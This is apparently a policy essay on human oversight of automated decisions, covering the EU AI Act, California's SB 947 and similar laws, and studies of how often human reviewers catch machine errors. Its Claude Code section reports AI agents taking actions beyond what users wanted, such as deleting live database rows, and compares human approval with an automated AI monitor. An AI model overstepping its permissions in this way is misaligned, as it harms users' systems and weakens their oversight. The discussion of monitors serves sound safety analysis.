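Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do much of her work before the agent starts. She would write down the rules, values and limits that should govern it, and when it must hand a case to a human. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise her instructions. At the lender, she might require the agent to refer every applicant with a documented illness, read a sample of those files each week, and widen the rule when she finds it misses parental leave.

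This fits awkwardly with Article 14(1), which concerns oversight "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and colleagues themselves treat oversight as something that happens while a system is operating, citing Melanie Fink's legal commentary on Article 14 among other sources. They answer that an agent's operation has its own phases. Someone sets a task, the agent acts, and someone inspects the result before the next round, so instructions for a running system belong to its period of use. That argument is convincing if the lender keeps revising the instructions, but much less so if an executive signs a policy once and nobody looks at it again.

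They also match their proposal to the abilities in Article 14(4). Records that people can read and compare with the instructions help the overseer monitor the agent, instructions expressed as reasons help her interpret what it did, and automatic tripwires let her intervene. But they match no part of the proposal to ability (b), awareness of automation bias. This omission matters because an overseer who reads the agent's own justifications may trust them too readily, just as she might have trusted its scores.

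It is not entirely clear who has to do this work. Baum and colleagues would have the provider make the agent controllable and the deployer write the instructions under Article 26. They leave open whether detailed instructions could amount to a substantial modification that turns the deployer into a provider. If so, a lender that takes oversight seriously would perversely acquire more legal duties than one that leaves the default settings alone.

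They accept that companies could turn the exercise into "oversight theatre", with well-kept documents that change nothing. They also think that current agents don't reliably follow such instructions, and that companies should postpone high-risk uses until they do. That conclusion depends on evidence about particular agents, and agents are improving quickly, so it is easier to defend as a condition each provider must meet than as a general verdict on the technology.

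### What guidance do providers have?

The European Commission has published very little guidance on agents specifically. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* confirms that the existing rules cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary". The Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, they discuss agentic systems only to help decide which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles*, 2026).

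Technical standards may matter more in practice. Once the EU recognises a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. A draft European standard on human oversight appeared on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The draft has clauses on how fast a person must be able to react, on overload, and on testing for automation bias. For biometric systems, it covers technical means of holding back unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

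The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. DIN also lists a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which will matter a great deal for fast agents. If a provider may review payouts afterwards in such cases, the overseer can improve later lending decisions but cannot stop a loan before it is paid out. If the provider must slow the agent down instead, she can still stop the loan, but the lender loses some of the speed it paid for.

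The Commission's science and ethics advisers would probably favour the slower agent. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, they called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Their criteria would cover the agent that deletes a database, which Annex III mostly does not cover. But the advisers cannot change the act, and standards organisations are now largely responsible for the details. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make those organisations' work more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

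## Which laws already name the decisions that a person must take?

Under the AI Act, companies mostly work out for themselves where in a workflow a person has to act. Other laws require a person for particular decisions, such as dismissing an employee or refusing to pay for an operation. One of the newest is California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

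### Amazon's automatic warnings

The best-known case behind such laws involves an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told the federal National Labor Relations Board that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. After The Verge published the letter, Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said supervisors could override the system.

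SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts the exchange and gives Amazon's figures. Between August 2017 and September 2018, the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a site that employed about 2,500. The figures don't include how often a supervisor stopped a dismissal, so we can't judge from them whether the override made any difference. Both of Amazon's statements could be true if supervisors were able to intervene but seldom did.

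### What SB 947 requires

The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

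The definition of a system covers almost any computation, from statistics to AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation and assists or replaces human discretion. A program that ranks workers by productivity clearly qualifies. An AI agent is a less clear case, because it might write a four-page report on an employee, and her employer could argue that the report is not simplified. That argument would probably fail if the report ended by recommending dismissal.

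Under SB 947, the reviewer may rely on the data "collected or used to produce" the output, or on other information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. Suppose the system flags a warehouse worker because his scanner was idle for 50 minutes. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will see the idle time and can honestly corroborate the output. If she asks his supervisor instead, she may learn that a conveyor had broken down. SB 947 allows either check, and reading the log takes less work.

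The employers' law firm CDF Labor Law reads the duty more strictly in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). It says the reviewer will need to look at evaluations, files and interviews, and it advises employers to document the review. A cautious employer may follow that advice, but the provision lists evaluations, files and interviews only as things that supporting information "may include".

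When the employer tells the employee of the decision, it must also give him a separate written notice. In the notice, the employer must state that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a human contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of his data that the system used. SB 947 gives him no right to put his side to the reviewer, so if nobody asked about the conveyor, he can explain it only after he has lost his job.

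California's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that employees can't sue under the law themselves.

The law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the authorities show that the employer used a system to make "a disciplinary or deactivation decision". The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. "Deactivation" is left over from an earlier draft, and the phrase omits dismissals. An employer could therefore argue that the burden never shifts when it fires someone, although a court might well treat the omission as a drafting error, since the same sentence later mentions termination.

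### What changed after the veto

McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, got a broader bill, SB 7, through the legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it that October. The table compares California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with SB 947 as it stood in June 2026, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), and with the final law.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
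|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees and independent contractors | The same | Employees |
| Decisions that need a person | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | The same | Discipline, dismissal |
| Notice before the employer uses a system | 30 days for workers; job applicants told when they apply | None | None |
| The reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, if need be from the system's own data |
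| What the worker can obtain | A copy of 12 months of data | The same | A description of the data |

In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools", and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input. McNerney dropped the advance notices, and the ban on customer ratings was gone by June. But Newsom did not criticise the human review in his message, so the veto doesn't explain why the review became weaker too.

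For much of 2026, SB 947's review requirement was stricter than SB 7's. In the April version, which California Legislature's *SB 947* summarises, a reviewer had to conduct an independent investigation even if the system had only assisted with the decision. By June this applied only when an employer relied primarily on the system, and by the end of August the bill required corroboration instead of an investigation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators also removed a clause that would have let workers sue.

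The removal of "deactivation" and contractors from SB 947 matters most for drivers and couriers who work through apps. In the EU, the 2024 directive on platform work requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, whether or not the worker is an employee. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. SB 947 gives Californian drivers no comparable protection when an app locks them out.

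### Too strict or too weak?

A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee in June that the bill regulated even low-risk tools, and that any misstep would expose small employers to costly litigation. The Chamber had made much the same case against SB 7 in its *Request for Veto*. The objection about low-risk tools had more force then, because the final law lets an employer use software to draw up shifts without human review, provided it doesn't use the software for an unlawful purpose. The complaint about small employers is fairer, since the law has no exemption for them.

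In *Veto Request*, state senator Choi (2025) raised two other objections to SB 7 that still apply. The bill covered decisions in which a human already took part, and it let unions waive the rules in a collective agreement. On the first point, the word "primarily" is surely meant to cover managers who mostly follow a score. The waiver is harder to defend, though SB 947 accepts it only if the agreement provides "protection from algorithmic management", a phrase the law does not define.

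Supporters cited a 2025 survey by the careers site ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, said they let it make final decisions without human input. Managers' reports may not match what they do, but even a much lower figure would mean many dismissals in a state as large as California.

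By contrast, SmarterArticles argues that SB 947 lets a person check a machine's conclusion with the machine's own numbers, so Amazon's old arrangement comes close to satisfying it. This is slightly overstated, because a supervisor who could have overridden a dismissal but never looked at it would not have corroborated anything, though one who glanced at the log probably would have. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, is more favourable but concedes that some of the state's new labour laws are narrow and that legislators scaled others down to get them passed.

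California requires a person to corroborate an algorithm's case against an individual worker, but a companion law requires only disclosure when AI causes a mass layoff by replacing jobs. The employer must add information about the job replacement to the advance notice it already owes, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

### Refusing medical care

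The rule for medical insurance in California is older and stricter. Insurers often decide before a treatment whether it is medically necessary, and refuse to pay if they think it isn't. The state has long allowed only licensed professionals to make these refusals. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds that include medical necessity. A licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issue must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

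Under the usual reading of the law, an AI agent can still approve treatment. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which taken literally would include approvals, but the ban on software covers only decisions that go against the patient. This difference makes sense in medicine because a doctor has already recommended the treatment, so the insurer's agent overrules a human judgement only when it refuses.

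Other states have copied the idea in different words. Texas prohibits using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", whereas Nebraska only prohibits making an algorithm the sole basis for one. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. If an agent reads the file and recommends refusal, and a doctor then signs, the insurer has a good defence in Nebraska and a doubtful one in Texas. These laws generally don't cover health plans that large employers fund themselves, because federal law prevents states from regulating those plans.

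### Legal work and arbitration

Descriptions of SB 574, California's new law on lawyers, differ on what work a person must do. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), which summarises the governor's announcement, says the law bars lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI. But the law firm Reed Smith wrote that an earlier version did not prohibit lawyers from drafting court filings with AI.

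The clearest limit in the bill that went to the governor concerns citations. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* quotes the bill as barring any citation in a court filing that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally read and verified". An agent could apparently write the whole brief as long as a responsible lawyer reads the cases it cites. The rule is a response to lawyers whom courts have repeatedly caught citing cases that AI had invented. It would not prevent a lawyer from filing a brief that cites real cases but misses the client's best argument.

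Late in the process, legislators changed "*the* attorney responsible" to "*an* attorney responsible". A firm with several lawyers on a case can therefore assign the reading to the most junior of them. That lawyer could still lose her licence, whereas SB 947 does not require a reviewer to have one.

SB 574 is much stricter about arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a judge, and bars them from delegating any decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association had recently launched an AI arbitrator for a limited class of cases, and Reed Smith concluded that parties to California-based arbitrations could not use it if the bill passed in that form. It is sensible to restrict arbitrators more than lawyers, because a judge will still read a lawyer's brief and an opponent will attack it, while courts rarely reopen an arbitrator's award.

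### Review after the decision

Some laws name the decisions but provide for human review only after they are made. Colorado's SB26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI act in 2026 and applies from January 2027, covers "consequential" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. If an automated system materially influenced a decision against someone, they can ask for meaningful human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. That condition makes the right weakest where a company has automated the most decisions, because reviewing them all would cost the most.

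From January 2027, businesses must follow California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which cover significant decisions about work, lending, housing, education and health care. Most of these rules don't apply if a business keeps a person involved from the start. Otherwise, the business generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it.

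To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who only rereads the scanner log could satisfy SB 947 and still fail this test. The privacy regulations continue to apply alongside SB 947, so they may require a better review from larger businesses. They usually don't cover smaller employers.

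In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets an online platform remove posts or suspend accounts automatically. Under Article 20, users have six months to complain. "Appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform cannot make them solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the rule, unlike the medical laws, protects both sides of a dispute.

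Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), doubt that such a late review can undo the harm of a wrongful removal. A shop that regains its account after three weeks has still lost those weeks' sales, and a post about an election may no longer matter by the time it reappears. Yet prior approval by a person is hardly feasible for platforms that make millions of these decisions a day. It would be more practical to require it only for a few severe measures, such as closing an account on which someone's income depends.

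### Force and nuclear weapons

Most existing limits on autonomous weapons are policies or promises rather than law. No treaty specifically requires a human to approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. States have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014 but had not agreed on one by the start of 2026. The existing law of war assumes human decision-makers. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, but it does not specify how close to the moment of firing they must make their decision.

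The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's staff, but the secretary can change it without Congress, and a victim can't enforce it. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets.

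In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration is a statement of policy, with no penalty and no one to enforce it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control of nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are not law, so a successor can drop them without asking a legislature.

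The 2022 commitment is nevertheless broader than the American statute in one respect, because it covers actions critical to *informing* a decision as well as those that execute it. If an AI system wrongly reports an incoming attack and a president has ten minutes to respond, the false report may settle the outcome even if a person is involved in every later step.

### What each choice of words invites

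These laws differ less in the decisions they name than in what they demand there.

| Rule | Decision | The person's part | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Disciplining or dismissing an employee | Any human corroborates the output, if it was the primary basis | Before | Labor commissioner, public prosecutors |
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing medical care | A licensed professional decides | Before | State insurance and health plan regulators |
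| EU platform work directive | Restricting or closing a worker's account | A human being decides | Before | National authorities and courts |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Adverse consequential decisions | Someone reviews the case, where commercially reasonable | After, on request | Attorney general |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Complaints about content and accounts | Qualified staff supervise | After, on complaint | National regulators and the Commission |

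Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other American state bans relying solely on a system for discipline or dismissal, though some impose duties on employers that rely primarily on one. A rule against sole reliance is easier to evade than one that covers primary reliance, because an employer can have a manager click to approve the decision and call that a second basis, as companies have tried to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

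The word "primarily" closes that loophole but opens another, because the employer is the first to judge what it primarily relied on. If it records the score as one factor among five, it doesn't have to give the employee notice, corroborate the score or describe his data. He may then never learn that a system was involved, and so have no reason to complain to the labor commissioner. The shifted burden of proof helps only after somebody has started a case. Requiring notice whenever a system contributed to a dismissal would fix much of this, though employers would have to send more notices.

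If a law requires a person only for refusals, companies can automate approvals and concentrate their staff on the harder cases, which is probably the best use of those staff. But such a law gives companies a reason to avoid calling a decision a refusal. An insurer might reject a claim because a form is incomplete or because the policy excludes the treatment, neither of which is a finding about medical necessity. California anticipated part of this by adding "delay" and "modify" to "deny". The rule also does nothing about harmful approvals, so it would be a poor model for payments, where approving is the more dangerous decision.

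Reviewing every case before the decision costs companies money, so they have an incentive to spend as little time as possible on each. If review happens only after a complaint, they save the most money by receiving few complaints, which they can achieve by making better decisions or by making the complaint form hard to find. Article 20 limits the second option by requiring complaint systems that are easy to use. It is vaguer about staff, who need only supervise, so a platform could let an agent settle a thousand complaints and have one qualified employee examine twenty of them.

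SB 947 requires "a human" but doesn't require that person to have training, seniority or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal. An employer could send the files to a contractor who has never seen the warehouse. Requiring a licence, as the medical laws do, makes reviewers scarcer and gives a professional board some power over them. But it doesn't ensure that they read the file, and licensed doctors have signed bulk denials for insurers.

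Leaving enforcement to public authorities alone spares employers many lawsuits, but enforcement then depends on the labor commissioner's budget. Suppose a proper review costs an employer $50 in staff time. If the $500 penalty were the only risk, skipping reviews would save money unless the authorities caught more than one in ten of the skipped reviews. Employers also risk punitive damages and legal fees if a prosecutor goes to court. A worker with his own right to sue would have a stronger reason to pursue a single case than a prosecutor who covers a whole state, and unlike the prosecutor, he would already know about the broken conveyor.

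## How often does human sign-off catch a wrong or dangerous action?

Laws like California's assume that a person who reviews a machine's decision will often notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in several settings, and people mostly did poorly. In a 2026 test with an AI agent, people blocked only about one dangerous command in seven. People did better in some other studies, usually because they were good at the task themselves or could check evidence beyond the machine's output.

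### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the user for permission before most commands, a practical example of prior approval. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision.

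A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment on permission prompts. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they knew the experiment only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester said yes.

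Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%). The check alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers would have added 0.6 percentage points.

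The formula for two independent reviewers predicts a slightly higher total, about 953. It assumes that the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the check's, in which case the testers would have blocked 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 16. They actually blocked 6, or 5%, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too.

This overlap matters less than how little the testers caught. Even if their mistakes had been unrelated to the automated check's, they would have added only 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who caught 70% of what the check missed would have stopped another 81 commands and raised the total to 97%. A person can therefore be worth adding to a good automated check, but only if she is much more attentive than these testers were.

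The testers' catch rate also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the experimenters randomized when the command appeared, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fast. But if the fall is real, it is a serious problem for prior approval, since an agent can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

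### How far can one trust these figures?

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It matters more whether the testers behaved like real users. They were not working on their own projects, and a programmer who might lose her own database would probably read more carefully. But people tend to try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. The company may also have unintentionally chosen the kind of command its check recognises best. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted.

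The same post conceded that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured typical reviewers rather than careful ones. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice helps only customers who will review more carefully than the testers did.

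A fair comparison also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who blocks everything catches every dangerous command. In the earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so its high catch rate did not come from blocking indiscriminately.

### What users approve in practice

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes for whole tasks. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most commands are probably harmless.

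The 39% shows that the same people are willing to say no to an agent, but it is not a catch rate either, since a user can reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about, whereas a single command gives her little to have an opinion on.

Many users avoid the prompts. About half of those who run the agent from the command line have written standing rules that approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A law requiring prior approval could forbid this, but many of these users would probably then click "approve" by reflex.

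Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

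### Doctors who deny claims in batches

An investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum suggests that even licensed professionals sometimes sign decisions about other people without reviewing them. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses software to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for that diagnosis. If the test or treatment claimed isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

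Internal records showed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per file, the work would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, and another recalled that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The company also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

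If the former employees are right, the doctors could not have caught any mistake that was visible only in the patient's file. Nobody knows how many of the denials were mistakes. One involved Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no *previous* deficiency. An independent doctor then read the medical record and decided the test had been necessary.

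Human review eventually worked, seven months after the test, when a reviewer independent of the insurer looked at the record. But Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial. At that rate, even a perfect appeal process would correct few of the mistakes.

### Clerks who almost never changed the computer's answer

In 2014 Poland's job centres began to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all help. Counsellors could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases.

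Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so they evidently knew how to do it and sometimes disagreed with the software. But a counsellor could accept a profile by doing nothing, whereas to change it she had to type a justification, and the program reminded her that it recorded every change. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December 2014 the average interview, which covered a 24-question questionnaire, lasted just over five minutes.

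The 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they also entered many of the answers from which the software calculated the profile. The form had no option for homelessness, for instance, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the person's main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. No one recorded these judgements, and the unemployed had no right of appeal.

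People who rarely override a machine may therefore still have a lot of discretion over its inputs. The override rate also differs from the share of errors people catch, which researchers can calculate only if they know which of the machine's answers were wrong.

### Automation bias in medicine

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting the errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

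| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists showed automation bias, because they could see the mammogram and still tended to go along with the tool's wrong suggestion. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment's simulated tool made many more errors than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the percentages may not carry over to real clinics.

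Studies of newer systems have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped them greatly but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias towards a large language model, even when it was wrong. More advanced training seems to offer some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect among radiology residents, but it tested only 20 of them.

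Fieldwork doesn't always confirm the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some real patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, and could not tell the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who hadn't. The patient in the room gave these doctors a source of information independent of the chatbot. But the result would look the same if they had ignored the chatbot, so it doesn't show that they could catch its errors.

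### Overseers who ignore good and bad advice alike

Oversight can fail for reasons other than too much trust. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had performed well.

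One group decided alone. A second group had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The experimenters told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the discriminatory AI reversed it and also led them to discriminate against Italians. The warning evidently didn't make them catch the bias.

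Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would mostly have earned more by following either AI completely. The researchers therefore concluded that the professionals showed an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. They overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and in interviews they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

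The experiment made fair choices somewhat less likely, because it paid participants for picking good performers and not for avoiding discrimination. But employers often do the same. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. In our lending example, an officer who reverses many of the agent's refusals may therefore be replacing its bias with her own rather than correcting its mistakes.

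### Why do people miss rare errors?

When an agent rarely makes serious mistakes, a human reviewer finds each one harder to catch. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it from searches for weapons in luggage and tumours in X-rays. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did (cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Targets are even rarer in breast screening in North America, where only three or four in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

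*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts typical miss rates at about 10% for common targets and 30–40% or more for rare ones. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare. This happens mainly because people want more evidence before they raise the alarm, rather than because they lose the ability to tell targets from harmless objects.

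A simple model shows why. Suppose a reviewer gets an impression of how suspicious each action looks, on a scale where harmless actions average 0 and dangerous ones average *d′*, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. She objects to anything above some threshold. If a share *p* of the actions is dangerous, she makes the fewest mistakes overall with a threshold of

*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*].

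Suppose a reviewer's *d′* is 2. If half the actions are dangerous, the best threshold is 1, and she misses 16% of the dangerous ones. If one in 100 is dangerous, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and she misses 90%. She can still tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well as before, but she misses more because she has learned that almost all suspicious actions turn out to be harmless.

That threshold is best only if a missed danger is no worse than a needless objection. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold for rare dangers goes back down to 1, though the reviewer will then also stop 16% of the harmless actions. But for the reviewer, objecting is often worse than missing a danger. The Polish counsellor had to write a justification when she objected, while the unemployed person suffered the harm if she let a wrong decision through.

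People also give up searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 participants' searches for targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

The percentages from picture searches won't transfer exactly to approving payments or commands. But participants in these experiments know what they are looking for. Nobody had told the Claude Code testers to look for a dangerous command, and some of them had approved 50 harmless commands before they saw one.

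### Which remedies work?

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many obvious remedies that have failed to stop people missing targets that rarely appear. Showing people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not help, nor did splitting the picture in two, and the effect persisted when people had to wait before answering. Filming participants made them better at finding targets in general but no less prone to miss the rare ones. Results for having two people search are mixed. A law that made reviewers wait ten seconds before approving an action would resemble the forced wait that failed here.

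Planting known targets worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 pictures and gave feedback on them, either spread through the task or in one block, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports in many countries similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

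A lender could likewise plant wrong refusals in an officer's queue. But in a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. An officer who keeps finding planted payslip errors may get better at spotting those, but no better at noticing when the agent has wrongly considered an applicant's illness. An earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over screening by two people.

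### When did people add something?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

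| Comparison | Effect of combining (*g*) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With whichever was better alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| With the better one, where people were better | +0.46 |
| With the better one, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

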